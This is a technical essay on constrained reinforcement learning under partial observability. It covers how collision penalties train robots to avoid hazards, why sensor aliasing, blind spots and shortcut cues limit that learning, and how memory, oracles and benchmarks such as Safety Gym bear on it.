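# Whether a trained policy can detect hazards from its own inputs and learn to avoid them from penalties

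## How a penalty trains avoidance, and why the inputs limit it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, a program scores the outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that actions with good scores become more frequent. Engineers train walking robots, drones and driving software this way. To keep these machines clear of people, they commonly add a penalty that lowers the score whenever the machine comes too close to a person, a wall or another hazard. After enough trials, the penalised behaviour becomes rarer. But the machine can learn to stop when somebody is in the way and carry on when nobody is only if the inputs to its trained network differ between the two situations and the network uses the difference. The penalty does not guarantee either condition.

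A delivery robot must pass through a doorway where a person may be standing. The *state* is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings, such as where the robot is, whether the door is open, and whether somebody is behind the frame. It includes facts that none of the robot's sensors register. The *observation* is the input the robot's network receives, such as a camera image or a row of distances from a lidar, which measures range with laser pulses. The *policy* is the network that maps the observation to an action. In the simplest case, the policy outputs a probability for each of two actions, go and wait, and the robot draws one action according to those probabilities. Designers attach a *reward* to the task, say 1 for getting through, and a separate *cost* to harm, say 1 for hitting a person. The robot works under *partial observability* when the observation does not determine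 the state, as happens whenever somebody could be out of view.

### The constrained objective and the price of a collision

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and cost apart. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, give the usual reason: it is hard to write a single score that strikes the right balance between getting the job done and doing no harm, and easier to state a limit on the harm. The objective then has this form:

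maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at time step t, E denotes the average over many runs of the policy, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more, and d is the safety budget. The limit applies to an average, so a robot that hits somebody once in a hundred trials complies with a budget of 0.01 collisions per trial. Published benchmarks can be much more lenient. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25, which leaves room for repeated contact with hazards.

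To solve the problem, many algorithms turn the limit into a price. Leaving out the discount, they form the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[Σₜ rₜ] − λ (E[Σₜ cₜ] − d)

and search for the policy π that makes it as large as possible, while they choose the weight λ ≥ 0 to make it as small as possible. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the policy simply maximises reward minus λ times cost. The weight works as an exchange rate. At λ = 10, one collision cancels ten successful passages.

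A designer can fix λ in advance, or the algorithm can adjust it during training, raising it when the average cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost falls below d. Tomilin and colleagues compared both approaches on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method that subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed λ met the safety limit on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level and 25% at the hardest. A method that learned λ met the limit on 88% at the easiest level and 100% at the two harder levels, though it seldom earned much reward at those two levels. Learning λ is therefore a better way to set it, but doesn't change what the policy receives as input.

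### What one training step changes

Suppose the network received observation o, the policy drew "go", and the trial ended with reward r and cost c. A policy-gradient algorithm, the most common kind for robots, computes r − λc and compares the result with a baseline b(o), its running estimate of what trials with that observation usually yield. If the trial did better than the baseline, the algorithm changes the network's weights so that "go" becomes slightly more probable the next time o comes in. If it did worse, "go" becomes slightly less probable. For a task of one step, the average change points in the direction

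E[ (r − λc − b(o)) · ∇ log π(a | o) ]

where ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction in which to move the weights so that action a becomes more probable under observation o.

The cost enters only the first factor, where it sets the size and sign of the change. The second factor depends on the observation, the action and the current weights. A collision therefore teaches the network to take that action less often when it receives similar inputs, but it does not add information about the person to those inputs. Once the robot is at work, it normally receives observations but no cost signal.

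A network uses the same weights for every observation, so a correction after a collision changes its behaviour under the image that preceded the collision and under other images that it processes in a similar way. A robot that has hit twenty simulated people can therefore learn to stop for a person it has not encountered before. It can also learn to stop for harmless objects, such as coat stands, if it processes images of them in a similar way to images of people.

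### A cost computed from the state, a policy confined to the observation

In a simulator, the program that computes the cost has the exact position of every object. CRAX assigns a cost when the robot touches a solid obstacle, or a cost that grows with how far the robot intrudes into a forbidden zone. For a two-link arm, the simulator samples points along both links and checks whether any of them lies inside a hazard. The policy receives either a list of joint positions and lidar readings or camera frames of 64 by 64 pixels, depending on the experiment, while the rule for the cost stays the same. Hogewind and colleagues make the same distinction by defining the cost as a function of the state and the action, and giving the policy observations that carry only part of the state.

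The penalty can depend on hazards that the policy's inputs don't show. For example, the laser may pass through a glass pane, or the door frame may hide a person, but the training program will still penalise the robot for each collision. Information about the state that is available during training but not to the deployed policy is called *privileged information*. Designers often use it on purpose, for instance by having a teacher with full access to the state train a student without that access.

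What happens when the penalty marks a danger that the input omits? Let two states, an empty doorway and an occupied one, produce the same observation o. Researchers call this *aliasing*, and it matters here because the two states call for different actions. Every trial in either state then updates the same quantity, the probability of going under o, and over many trials the updates follow the average

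Σₛ P(s | o) · [ r(s, go) − λ c(s, go) ]

in which P(s | o) is the share of trials with observation o in which the true state is s. If the average beats the value of waiting, the robot goes more often. If it falls short, the robot goes less often. In neither case can it go when the doorway is empty and wait when it is not, because π(go | o) is one number and both states share it.

Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan worked this out for tasks of many steps in the mid-1990s, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. They defined the value of an observation as the average value of the states behind it, weighted by how often each occurs. They proved that small shifts of probability towards actions with above-average value raise the agent's long-run reward until it reaches a local maximum. Training can therefore improve a policy's average results even when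 states share an observation. More trials make the estimate of the average value more accurate, but they don't help the agent tell the two states apart. For this reason, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of training in the simulator would let such an agent act optimally. Their example is a car that cannot tell an ambulance from other traffic.

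When a policy can't tell two states apart, the reward it misses can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with two states that look identical to the agent. In one state, action A earns a reward of R and action B loses R; in the other, B earns R and A loses it. The right action moves the agent to the other state, and the wrong one leaves it where it is. An agent that can tell the states apart earns R at every step. One that always picks the same action earns R once at best, then loses R at every later step. Choosing between the actions with equal probability does better, averaging zero, but still falls short by R per step, and that gap grows without limit as R increases.

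The agent in their example can avoid the problem by remembering its previous action and alternating between A and B. It chooses wrongly on at most the first step and earns R from then on. Memory can distinguish states that look the same in a single observation. For the delivery robot, a camera image from two seconds ago may show a person walking towards the door who is now hidden behind its frame. Hogewind and colleagues therefore let their policy act on a compressed summary of past observations and actions. The aliasing argument then applies to histories instead of single observations, and it still holds wherever the history contains no trace of the hazard.

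### The doorway in numbers

Suppose a person is present in 10% of trials. Going always earns a reward of 1, but it also brings a penalty of 1 if a person is present. Waiting brings no reward or penalty.

If a robot's policy receives the same observation in every trial, no penalty weight λ can train it to wait only when a person is present. The average reward is 1 − 0.1λ for going and 0 for waiting, so training pushes the policy to always go if λ is below 10 and always wait if λ is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions tie.

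Now add a detector to the inputs. It fires in 90% of the trials with a person and in 5% of those without. An alarm comes in 0.09 + 0.045 = 13.5% of all trials, and in two thirds of these a person really is there. In the other 86.5% the detector stays silent, and a person is present in about 1.2% of those. The policy can now treat the two observations differently, and each has its own break-even price:

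- after an alarm, going pays only if 1 > (2/3)λ, that is, for λ below 1.5;
- after silence, going pays if 1 > (0.01/0.865)λ, that is, for λ below 86.5.

For any penalty weight λ between 1.5 and 86.5, the best policy waits when the alarm sounds and otherwise goes. It earns 0.865 per trial and hits a person in 1% of trials. Below that range the best policy always goes, and above it the best policy always waits. The designer can therefore be wrong about λ by a factor of fifty and still get the same sensible behaviour, whereas the blind policy switches from always going to always waiting at a single value of λ.

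A fair comparison allows both policies to hit someone in at most 1% of trials. The blind policy can meet that limit only by going in one trial out of ten, chosen at random, which earns 0.10. A policy with perfect sight goes whenever the doorway is clear, earning 0.90 and hitting nobody.

| Policy | Reward per trial | Trials with a collision | Collisions per passage attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, always goes | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |
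| Blind, goes one time in ten | 0.10 | 1% | 10% |
| Blind, always waits | 0 | 0 | no passages |
| With detector, waits on alarm | 0.865 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Perfect sight | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most to anyone standing in the doorway. The constraint cut the blind robot's collisions tenfold, but only by making it leave home less often. When it does set off, it is as dangerous as it was before training. An evaluation that measures only total cost would rate the blind random policy and the policy with the detector as equally safe.

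Aliasing remains even with the detector, but only in the silent trials, where the occasional missed person looks exactly like an empty doorway. If the budget is halved to 0.5%, the robot can comply only by holding back at random in half of the silent trials, which lowers the reward from 0.865 to about 0.43. To earn more within that budget, the robot needs a better detector, because changing the penalty would not help.

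### How much the sensor allows, and how much training finds

The doorway is simple enough to solve by hand. For richer tasks, *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives an upper bound on the reward that any policy can reach with a given sensor, regardless of network size or training method. The bound combines the best reward that a fixed plan of action can reach without any sensor and the amount of information that the observation carries about the state. Increasing either quantity never lowers the bound.

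Majumdar and colleagues applied their bound to a simulated robot facing six randomly placed cylinders. The robot takes one reading from a depth sensor, then commits to one of ten preset paths. It earns 1 if it gets through without a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of a safe passage. For a five-ray sensor, the upper bound on that probability was 0.79, with 95% confidence. A network with a fifty-ray sensor reached about 0.86, which no amount of training can achieve with five rays. The researchers trained their network to predict the clearance along each path, without any penalties, but the bound also covers policies trained with penalties.

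Aliasing does damage only where states that produce the same observation call for different actions. In another of their examples, a robot has to reach a goal cell without stepping into lava, and the sequence left, right, right gets it there from every possible starting cell. With a sensor that returns pure noise, this plan earns 3.425 over five steps, against a computed upper bound of 3.5, so the robot loses little reward by being blind. Similarly, if the delivery robot had a second corridor that people never use, the penalty alone could teach a blind policy to take it, and the robot would never hit anyone. Some apparently successful avoidance is therefore a learned detour that involves no detection, and it works only as long as the hazards stay where they were in training.

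Inputs that allow a good policy do not guarantee that training will get close to it. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) separated the loss due to limited inputs from the loss due to learning, using a control problem small enough to solve exactly. The agent observes and steers one quantity, while a second quantity that it never observes keeps pushing the first. The score combines squared deviation and squared effort, so it measures control performance, not safety. The best policy that uses only the current observation does 10.4% worse than an ideal controller. Standard actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates how good a situation is and an actor adjusts the policy by those estimates, has its equilibrium at a policy a further 35% worse. Because the critic has no term for the hidden quantity, the effect of that quantity is misattributed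 to the observed one. The critic therefore overestimates about fifteenfold how sharply the value changes with deviation, which makes the actor steer much too hard.

This result comes from a preprint on a single linear problem without a safety constraint, and the simulations only partly support the theory. Six runs that started at the best policy all drifted away from it, but after 1.2 million steps they were still far short of the predicted resting point. How much of the effect carries over to robots trained with collision penalties is unknown. The distinction is still useful because the two shortfalls have different remedies. In Gözel's problem, giving the critic the full state removes the drift. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) shows more generally that, for algorithms with linear approximation, giving the critic the state removes the error terms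 due to aliasing from the bound on learning. However, in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero (2021) found that a common version of this scheme is unsound and proposed a corrected one.

However, the critic is used only during training. A critic with access to the person's position can estimate the expected penalty for going through the doorway more accurately, but the deployed policy must still choose based on the observation it gets. A better critic helps a policy reach the best performance its inputs allow, and only better inputs can raise that limit.

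### Sensed, recognised, acted on

A penalty can train a policy to avoid a hazard, such as a person, only if three conditions hold. The hazard must be *sensed*, meaning that the policy's inputs differ when a person is present, at least in how often each input occurs. It must be *recognised*, meaning that the network extracts this difference from everything else in the input. And it must be *acted on*, meaning that the probabilities of the actions depend on what the network has extracted. Information about the person passes from the state to the observation, then to the network's internal features, and then to the action, and a later stage cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost.

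At the doorway, a robot whose camera points at the floor fails at sensing. If the camera captures the person but the network's internal features are the same for a person and a coat stand, the robot fails at recognition. The detector in the worked example supplies a ready-made alarm, so the network doesn't have to recognise people itself. An input of this kind is a *hazard channel*, and it helps a lot. Tomilin and colleagues found that safe behaviour was harder to learn from camera frames than from joint positions and lidar readings, with the same hazards and the same penalties. But even a perfect hazard channel doesn't guarantee the third condition, that the robot's action depends on the alarm. With λ below 1.5 the robot goes whether or not the alarm is on, and with λ above 86.5 it always waits, so in neither case has it learned to respond to people.

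Finding out which condition failed in a collision takes experiments. If a separate classifier, trained on the robot's recorded observations, can tell occupied doorways from empty ones, then the sensors picked up the hazard. If a classifier can do the same from the network's internal activations, then the information reached at least that point in the network. To test whether the policy uses the information, an experimenter can add a person to an otherwise unchanged scene and check whether the probability of going drops.

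A network can fail to recognise a hazard because it has learned to respond to a *shortcut cue*, a feature that merely accompanied the hazard in training. Suppose a motion-activated lamp hangs over the door, and in training it was lit in every trial with a person and dark in every trial without one. A policy that responds to the lamp and a policy that responds to the person's outline take the same actions in all of these trials. Both earn 0.90 and neither hits anybody, so the penalty cannot favour the second policy over the first. If the bright lamp is easier to pick out of an image than a person, the network may well learn to respond to the lamp. Once the bulb burns out, a robot that relies on it will go in every trial and hit a person in 10% of them, the same rate as the blind policy that always goes, even though the person is in plain view of the camera.

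Cues like this can be useful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues rely on them when they assume that emergency vehicles, which their agent has no feature for recognising, may still differ from other traffic in size or colour. They train a separate model on such correlations to predict where the agent will go wrong. A cue works as long as the correlation holds. Test trials drawn from the same conditions as the training trials cannot show whether a policy depends on the lamp, because the lit lamp and the person still appear together in all of them. Testing for this requires trials that separate the two, with a person under a dark lamp or a lit lamp over an empty doorway. Adding such trials to the training set also lets the penalty discourage reliance on the lamp, because a policy that follows it will hit people when the lamp is dark and be penalised.

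## Hazards missing from the input or blurred in it

An agent's input can omit a hazard, or it can indicate the hazard with errors and without its location. The agent can combine many unreliable signals over time, but if the input omits the hazard, it needs another source of information. Researchers have studied both problems in simulated worlds small enough for them to know the true state at every step and calculate what a better-informed agent would have done.

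### Observations that hide an unacceptable action

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot tell an ambulance from other traffic and that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. More training in that simulator would not help, so the researchers leave the policy unchanged. They use their second model, which predicts where the policy will go wrong, to decide when the agent should ask for help.

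Their definition of a blind spot relies on an *oracle*, a person or a device with better sensors that can judge the agent's actions in the true state. Let A(s, a) be 0 if the oracle accepts action a in state s and 1 if it does not, and let π(o) be the action that the agent learned in simulation for observation o. Then o is a *blind spot* if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one state s that produces o.

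Under this definition, a single bad state is enough to make an input a blind spot, however rare that state is. In the doorway example, if the robot goes when the detector is silent, that silence is a blind spot, because a person is present in 1.2% of the silent trials.

A single "unacceptable" verdict proves that an observation is a blind spot. "Acceptable" verdicts make a blind spot less likely but can't rule it out, however many there are, because each covers only the state behind the observation at that moment, and the same observation may later come from a different state. A robot that passes fifty silent doorways has a 56% chance of meeting nobody and collecting fifty acceptable verdicts. If a person were present in only one such trial in a thousand, the chance would be 95%.

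### Learning from demonstrations and corrections

In *corrections*, the agent acts while the oracle watches. The oracle stops the agent at each unacceptable action and tells it what to do instead. In *demonstrations*, the oracle performs the task itself, and a program compares each of the oracle's actions with the one the agent would have taken.

Demonstrations take less effort to collect than corrections, but they are harder to interpret. A driver may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, so an agent that acts differently from the demonstrator isn't necessarily wrong. Demonstrations also include few labels from the situations that unskilled drivers get into, because skilled drivers avoid them. Corrections label the agent's own actions in the situations it reaches, although the oracle still intervenes before the agent gets deep into danger.

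Either way, the same observation can receive conflicting labels. The researchers reconcile them with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for inferring true labels from unreliable ones. The algorithm alternates between estimating which observations are blind spots and estimating how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label. A classifier then learns to predict, from the features the agent has, which unvisited observations are blind spots. This gives every observation a probability of being a blind spot.

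At run time, if the map gives the current observation a blind-spot probability above a threshold, the agent asks the oracle for the best action and takes it. Otherwise it follows its own policy. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of flagged observations in held-out data matches the estimated share of blind spots. This treats a needless question as being as bad as a missed danger. A designer who considers accidents worse than interruptions would lower the threshold and accept more questions.

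### Results in two games

The researchers tested the method on altered versions of two simple video games. In one, Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. Its inputs are the paddle's position and the fruit's two coordinates. All fruit is good during training. In the altered game, which stands in for the real world, some fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points if it is directly underneath, but its inputs don't show which fruit is bad.

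In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and training rewards it for flying high. The altered game includes copper pipes, where the agent loses 100 points for flying high. The inputs give the heights of the pipes but not their material.

The oracle in these experiments was a program trained with access to the missing feature. A strict version accepted only the best action, and a lenient version rejected only the more serious mistakes. In "reviewed" demonstrations, the oracle judged every mismatch afterwards. The results below show the agent's rewards in FlappyBird and the share of steps at which it asked for help.

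| Source of the labels | Reward, strict oracle | Asked | Reward, lenient oracle | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| None, always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

Among the learned maps, the one built from the lenient oracle's corrections gave the best result. With it, the agent asked the oracle at only 14% of steps and recovered 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking. However, its score of −125 still includes penalties for flying high at copper pipes, so the map missed real dangers.

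The agent did worse with a map built from the lenient oracle's reviewed demonstrations than with no map, even though the review had made the labels more accurate. At the start of an approach, the oracle flew low where the agent would have climbed. A small climb at that point does little harm, so the review marked these observations as safe. The agent therefore climbed without asking and reached heights that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, the mismatches would have counted as warnings, and the agent would have asked early enough to stay low.

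In Catcher, the quality of the map depended heavily on where the labels came from. The F1 score combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the map flags, and equals 1 for a perfect map. With a strict oracle and labels from randomly chosen states, the map scored 0.994 on observations without labels, compared with 0.45 to 0.48 when the labels came from demonstrations or corrections. Random states give much better coverage, but nobody can put a real car into random traffic situations to collect labels.

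Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, partly filled the gaps that corrections leave. They estimated how each game moves from one observation to the next, then extended each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward, to observations the oracle had kept the agent from reaching. This raised the reward in both games.

They also found that a better classifier can make the agent less safe. When the demonstrator in Catcher chose any acceptable action instead of always the best one, the labels became more varied, and Dawid-Skene identified the true label of 93% of observations instead of 48%. Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were and so set the threshold too high, and the agent asked at 15% of steps instead of 29%. A map therefore needs to be tested with the agent in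 action.

### When no other feature marks the danger

The map can generalise only if blind spots correlate with features the agent has. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state this assumption, but their experiments don't test it, because at least one of the games has the correlation built in. Bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the fruit's horizontal position is one of the agent's three inputs, so a classifier can learn to ask for help when the fruit is on the right without any other information about the fruit.

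If bad fruit could instead fall anywhere, every observation in which the agent moves under a fruit would be a blind spot, and a correct map would flag all of them. The map would not help the agent choose when to ask, so the agent would have to ask about every fruit or accept the average rate of bad ones. In the original game, the correlation between location and bad fruit lets the agent ask about fewer fruit, but it must still ask about good fruit on the right because the map cannot distinguish it from bad fruit in the same place.

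The correlation can also break after training, as with the lamp over the doorway. If the map had learned to flag large white vans, the agent would drive past small yellow ambulances without asking.

Novelty detection doesn't solve the problem. As Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, it needs features that distinguish the new case from the old ones. If an ambulance produces the same input as a familiar van, it won't be detected as new. Estimates of the policy's own uncertainty fail for a similar reason, because the same input appeared many times in training and the learned action worked well.

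The remaining option is to bring in information from outside, as the oracle does when it answers the agent's question about a fruit using a feature that the agent's inputs lack. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, go further and use imitation learning on human demonstrations to find important features that the human uses and the agent ignores. Since people make mistakes too, they then train maps of both the human's and the agent's blind spots and use them to decide which of the two should be in control. The approach presupposes that the recorded demonstrations contain the missing features, so it cannot find the colour of the fruit if no sensor recorded it.

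### Telling a blind spot from a careless error

An agent that hits obstacles may be unable to perceive them, or it may perceive them and act badly. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate these causes by observing behaviour. An observer who knows the true state and the best policy records what the agent (a program or a person) does in each state.

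The model has two unknowns. The first is a mask b, a list of zeros and ones that marks the features the actor cannot perceive. The second is a noise level η, the probability that the actor picks an action at random. For each combination, the model calculates how probable the recorded actions would be:

P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) P(η) · Πᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) π\*(aᵢ | s, η)

Here oᵢ is the i-th true state with the masked features removed, P(s | oᵢ) describes how the actor fills in the missing features, and π\* is the best policy for the filled-in state, disturbed by the noise. Errors that recur whenever a particular feature matters suggest that the feature is masked, while scattered errors suggest noise.

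The researchers first tried this on a ten-by-ten grid with one object, which the agent should collect if it is green and avoid if it is red. They trained an agent that could not perceive colour and treated every object as green, and they replaced 10% of its actions with random ones. From 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a probability of 70% to the correct mask, with colour missing and both distances intact. It overestimated the noise, at 40% instead of 10%, but including noise in the model still helped. When the true noise was 30%, a version with the noise fixed at 1% attributed random actions to blind spots that did not exist.

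A second test used human participants, who prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were errors: 7% came from confusing salt with sugar, and 17% from forgetfulness and other causes. The model had to identify which of 14 ingredient locations a participant could not tell apart, choosing at most three. It chose exactly the right pair in about 30% of cases, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. An engineer who used it to decide where to put labels would still be wrong more often than right.

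The researchers propose adding sensors where the model finds a blind spot and improving training where it finds other errors. For a neural network, that step needs one more check. A network that never learned to use the colour its camera captures would act just like one with a black-and-white camera, so the model would infer the same mask for both, even though only the second needs a new camera. A classifier trained on the recorded inputs could tell the two cases apart.

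### A grid with noisy, ambiguous readings

In Catcher, the agent has no information about the type of fruit. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study a hazard that the agent senses only poorly. Their agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid from the middle of the left edge to a goal on the opposite side. It receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, where it stays once it arrives, and a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell.

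After each move, the agent receives one of five readings (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal) instead of its position. The readings are noisy, because in 10% of steps the simulator draws one of the five at random. They are also aliased, so a reading of "unsafe" does not identify which unsafe cell the agent is in. In 30% of steps, the simulator replaces the agent's chosen direction with a random one.

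Reward and cost are both multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so an agent that arrives at step T earns 10 × 0.9ᵀ in total. The limit on the expected total cost is about 0.692. One visit to an unsafe cell at step 4 adds 0.9⁴ = 0.66 to the total cost, so the limit allows roughly one early visit per run. The researchers chose this limit so that some policy could stay strictly below it at every memory length they tested.

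They calculated three reference policies to measure how much poor sight reduces the reward. The last column converts each reward into the step at which an agent guaranteed to arrive would earn the same amount.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Equivalent arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation, with the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 | step 8.3 |
| Partial observation, with the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 | step 10.2 |
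| Partial observation, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 | step 8.9 |

In this grid, partial observation reduces the reward by 18% when the limit is in place. Removing the limit recovers part of that loss but nearly doubles the cost, and the agent still gets less reward than one with full observation that obeys the limit.

The two figures for partial observation come from SARSOP, a planning program that has the exact rules of the grid and lacks only the agent's position. Its solutions are approximate, so the best possible reward under the limit may be slightly above 3.426. A learning agent would have to work without the grid's rules.

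### From a history to a belief

Memory helps in the grid because each reading and each move carries some information about position. The standard way to combine them is a *belief*, a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. After the agent takes action a and receives reading o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability that the move led to each cell, given the old belief b and the movement probabilities P. The factor O(o | s′) then gives more weight to cells that produce the reading more often. The agent then rescales the results to add up to 1.

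Remembering its last action can help an agent work out where it is when its current reading is ambiguous. For example, suppose a safe corridor has an unsafe cell above it and another below, and the agent has just received the reading "unsafe". Without memory, the two cells are equally likely, so the agent can only guess which direction leads back to the corridor. If it remembers that it was in the corridor one step ago and chose to move up, it can use the grid's rules to tell the cells apart. Choosing up moves the agent up with probability 0.775 and down with probability 0.075. An unsafe cell produces the reading "unsafe" with probability 0.92, and a safe cell with probability 0.02. The agent is therefore in the upper cell with probability 91%, in the lower one with probability 9%, and still in the corridor with probability less than 1%.

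From some unsafe cells, the planned policy with partial observation tends to head for the border of the grid instead of the central corridor, unlike the policy with full observation. Zaccaria and colleagues relate this caution to the remaining uncertainty about position. The detour probably helps because, under the grid's rules, border cells have their own reading and a move against the wall leaves the agent in place. An agent at the border therefore has a better idea of its position and fewer ways to drift into danger. The detour takes time, which is consistent with the later equivalent arrival.

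### What the guarantee covers

Computing an exact belief requires knowing the rules of the world, and the history it depends on grows with every step. The learning method of Zaccaria and colleagues therefore uses a *window* of the last l actions and l + 1 readings. It treats each possible window as a separate state and applies the Lagrangian scheme, with a learned penalty weight, to these states.

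The guarantee depends mainly on an assumption called *filter stability*. Under this assumption, whenever two different beliefs are updated with the same action and reading, the distance between them shrinks to at most 1 − κ times its previous value, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. Old information then loses its influence at a steady rate, so forgetting it does limited damage. The assumption can hold when the world changes quickly compared with how much the readings reveal. The guarantee also requires that some policy keep the cost strictly below the limit.

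Under these assumptions, they prove that the window changes the expected reward and the expected cost of any policy by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. They then bound two averages over all the policies that the algorithm produces during training: the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost. Both bounds consist of terms that depend on δ(l), a term for errors in estimating values, and a term that falls with the square root of the number of training rounds. By their account, this is the first result that limits both quantities after a finite amount of learning in such problems.

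The bounds apply to averages, so some policies may exceed the limit while others stay below it. The last policy, which an engineer would probably deploy, has no guarantee of its own. The bounds can also be very loose. With γ = 0.9, δ(l) equals 200(1 − κ)ˡ, while no policy in the grid can earn more than 10. If κ were 0.5, a window of four actions would give δ = 12.5, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. Getting δ below 0.1 would take a window of eleven actions, and there are about 10¹⁵ different windows of that length. The researchers treat κ as unknown in their experiments, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

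In practice, short windows did better than the formula might suggest. The next table gives average results after 10,000 rounds of training with the limit. Each cost is the limit plus the reported excess.

| Actions remembered | Possible full windows | Reward | Cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 1.233 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.991 |
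| 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.929 |

Memory both raised the reward and lowered the cost, which changing the penalty weight would not be expected to do. But even with four remembered actions, the agent's cost exceeded the limit by a third. One reason is that the algorithm adjusts the penalty using the cost calculated in a simplified model based on windows, and a policy that stays within the limit in that model can exceed it in the actual grid. Setting a stricter limit in the model reduced the actual cost but also lowered the reward somewhat.

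The learned policies also had an advantage that a robot would lack, because in the main experiments the algorithm received exact values for each policy instead of estimating them from trial runs. When the researchers replaced these values with estimates, the results generally moved further from the optimum in both reward and cost.

### Hazards that memory can and cannot recover

Bayes' rule shows when a longer memory will help. For a hazard that is either present or absent throughout, the odds after n observations are

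prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is the probability of the new observation, given everything before it, if the hazard is present, divided by its probability if the hazard is absent. In the grid, the reading "unsafe" is 46 times as probable in an unsafe cell as in any other. The agent moves between readings, so its belief also has to account for movement, but evidence of this strength makes remembering worthwhile.

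In Catcher, good and bad fruit fall straight down from the top of the screen at the same speed. On the right half, where both occur, every factor is exactly 1, so the odds that a fruit is bad are the same after a hundred frames as after the first. An agent with perfect memory therefore does no better than one with none. In FlappyBird, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it, the material of the pipe changes only the score, although the game's story is that copper pipes cause heavy wind. If that wind pushed the bird, it would show up in the bird's velocity, which is one of the inputs.

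The guarantee for windows does not change this, because it compares the learned policy with the best policy that uses the full history of observations. In such a case, that policy cannot detect the hazard either.

The delivery robot can store its sighting of a person who has just walked behind the door frame, and a shield (a run-time filter that blocks unsafe actions) can use the same record. If the person stands there for ten minutes, a short window of past observations will no longer contain the sighting, so the robot needs a memory that retains it. If the person was there before the robot arrived and gives no sign of being there, the robot has no sighting to store. It then needs a sensor that can see behind the frame, or somebody who can tell it that the way is clear.

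## Safety Gym and its successors: from labelled hazard readings to camera images

The grids and games of the previous section had few enough inputs that researchers could calculate what a better-informed agent would do. A robot that drives around a dozen obstacles, in a new arrangement every time, meets too many situations for that calculation. Its network has to generalise, and researchers commonly test whether it can in simulated arenas derived from one benchmark, Safety Gym. The original arena gave the robot a separate, labelled reading for each kind of hazard. Later experiments kept the same kind of penalty but replaced these readings with finer ones or with camera images, so researchers can see how much of the robot's success depended on the labels.

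### Robots, tasks and costs

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments built at OpenAI. It has three robots, called Point, Car and Doggo. Point slides across a flat floor and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. Doggo has four legs, each with three controls, and has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

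Each robot has three tasks: driving to a target area (Goal), pressing the highlighted button among several (Button), and pushing a box into a target area (Push). As soon as the robot succeeds, a new target appears. Every combination of robot and task comes in versions with no hazards, some hazards, and many hazards, which makes 18 environments with hazards. These contain five kinds of object that the robot may have to avoid.

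| Object | What it is | What the robot must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard zone | A circle on the floor with no physical body | Enter it |
| Vase | A small block that slides when pushed | Touch or move it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed barrier | Touch it |
| Wrong button | A button that is not the current target | Press it |
| Gremlin | An object that keeps moving | Touch it |

The simulator assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which the robot does at least one of the forbidden things, and 0 to every other step. Episodes last 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the limit in their experiments at an average cost of 25 per episode, so a robot can spend an average of 2.5% of its steps in violation and still comply.

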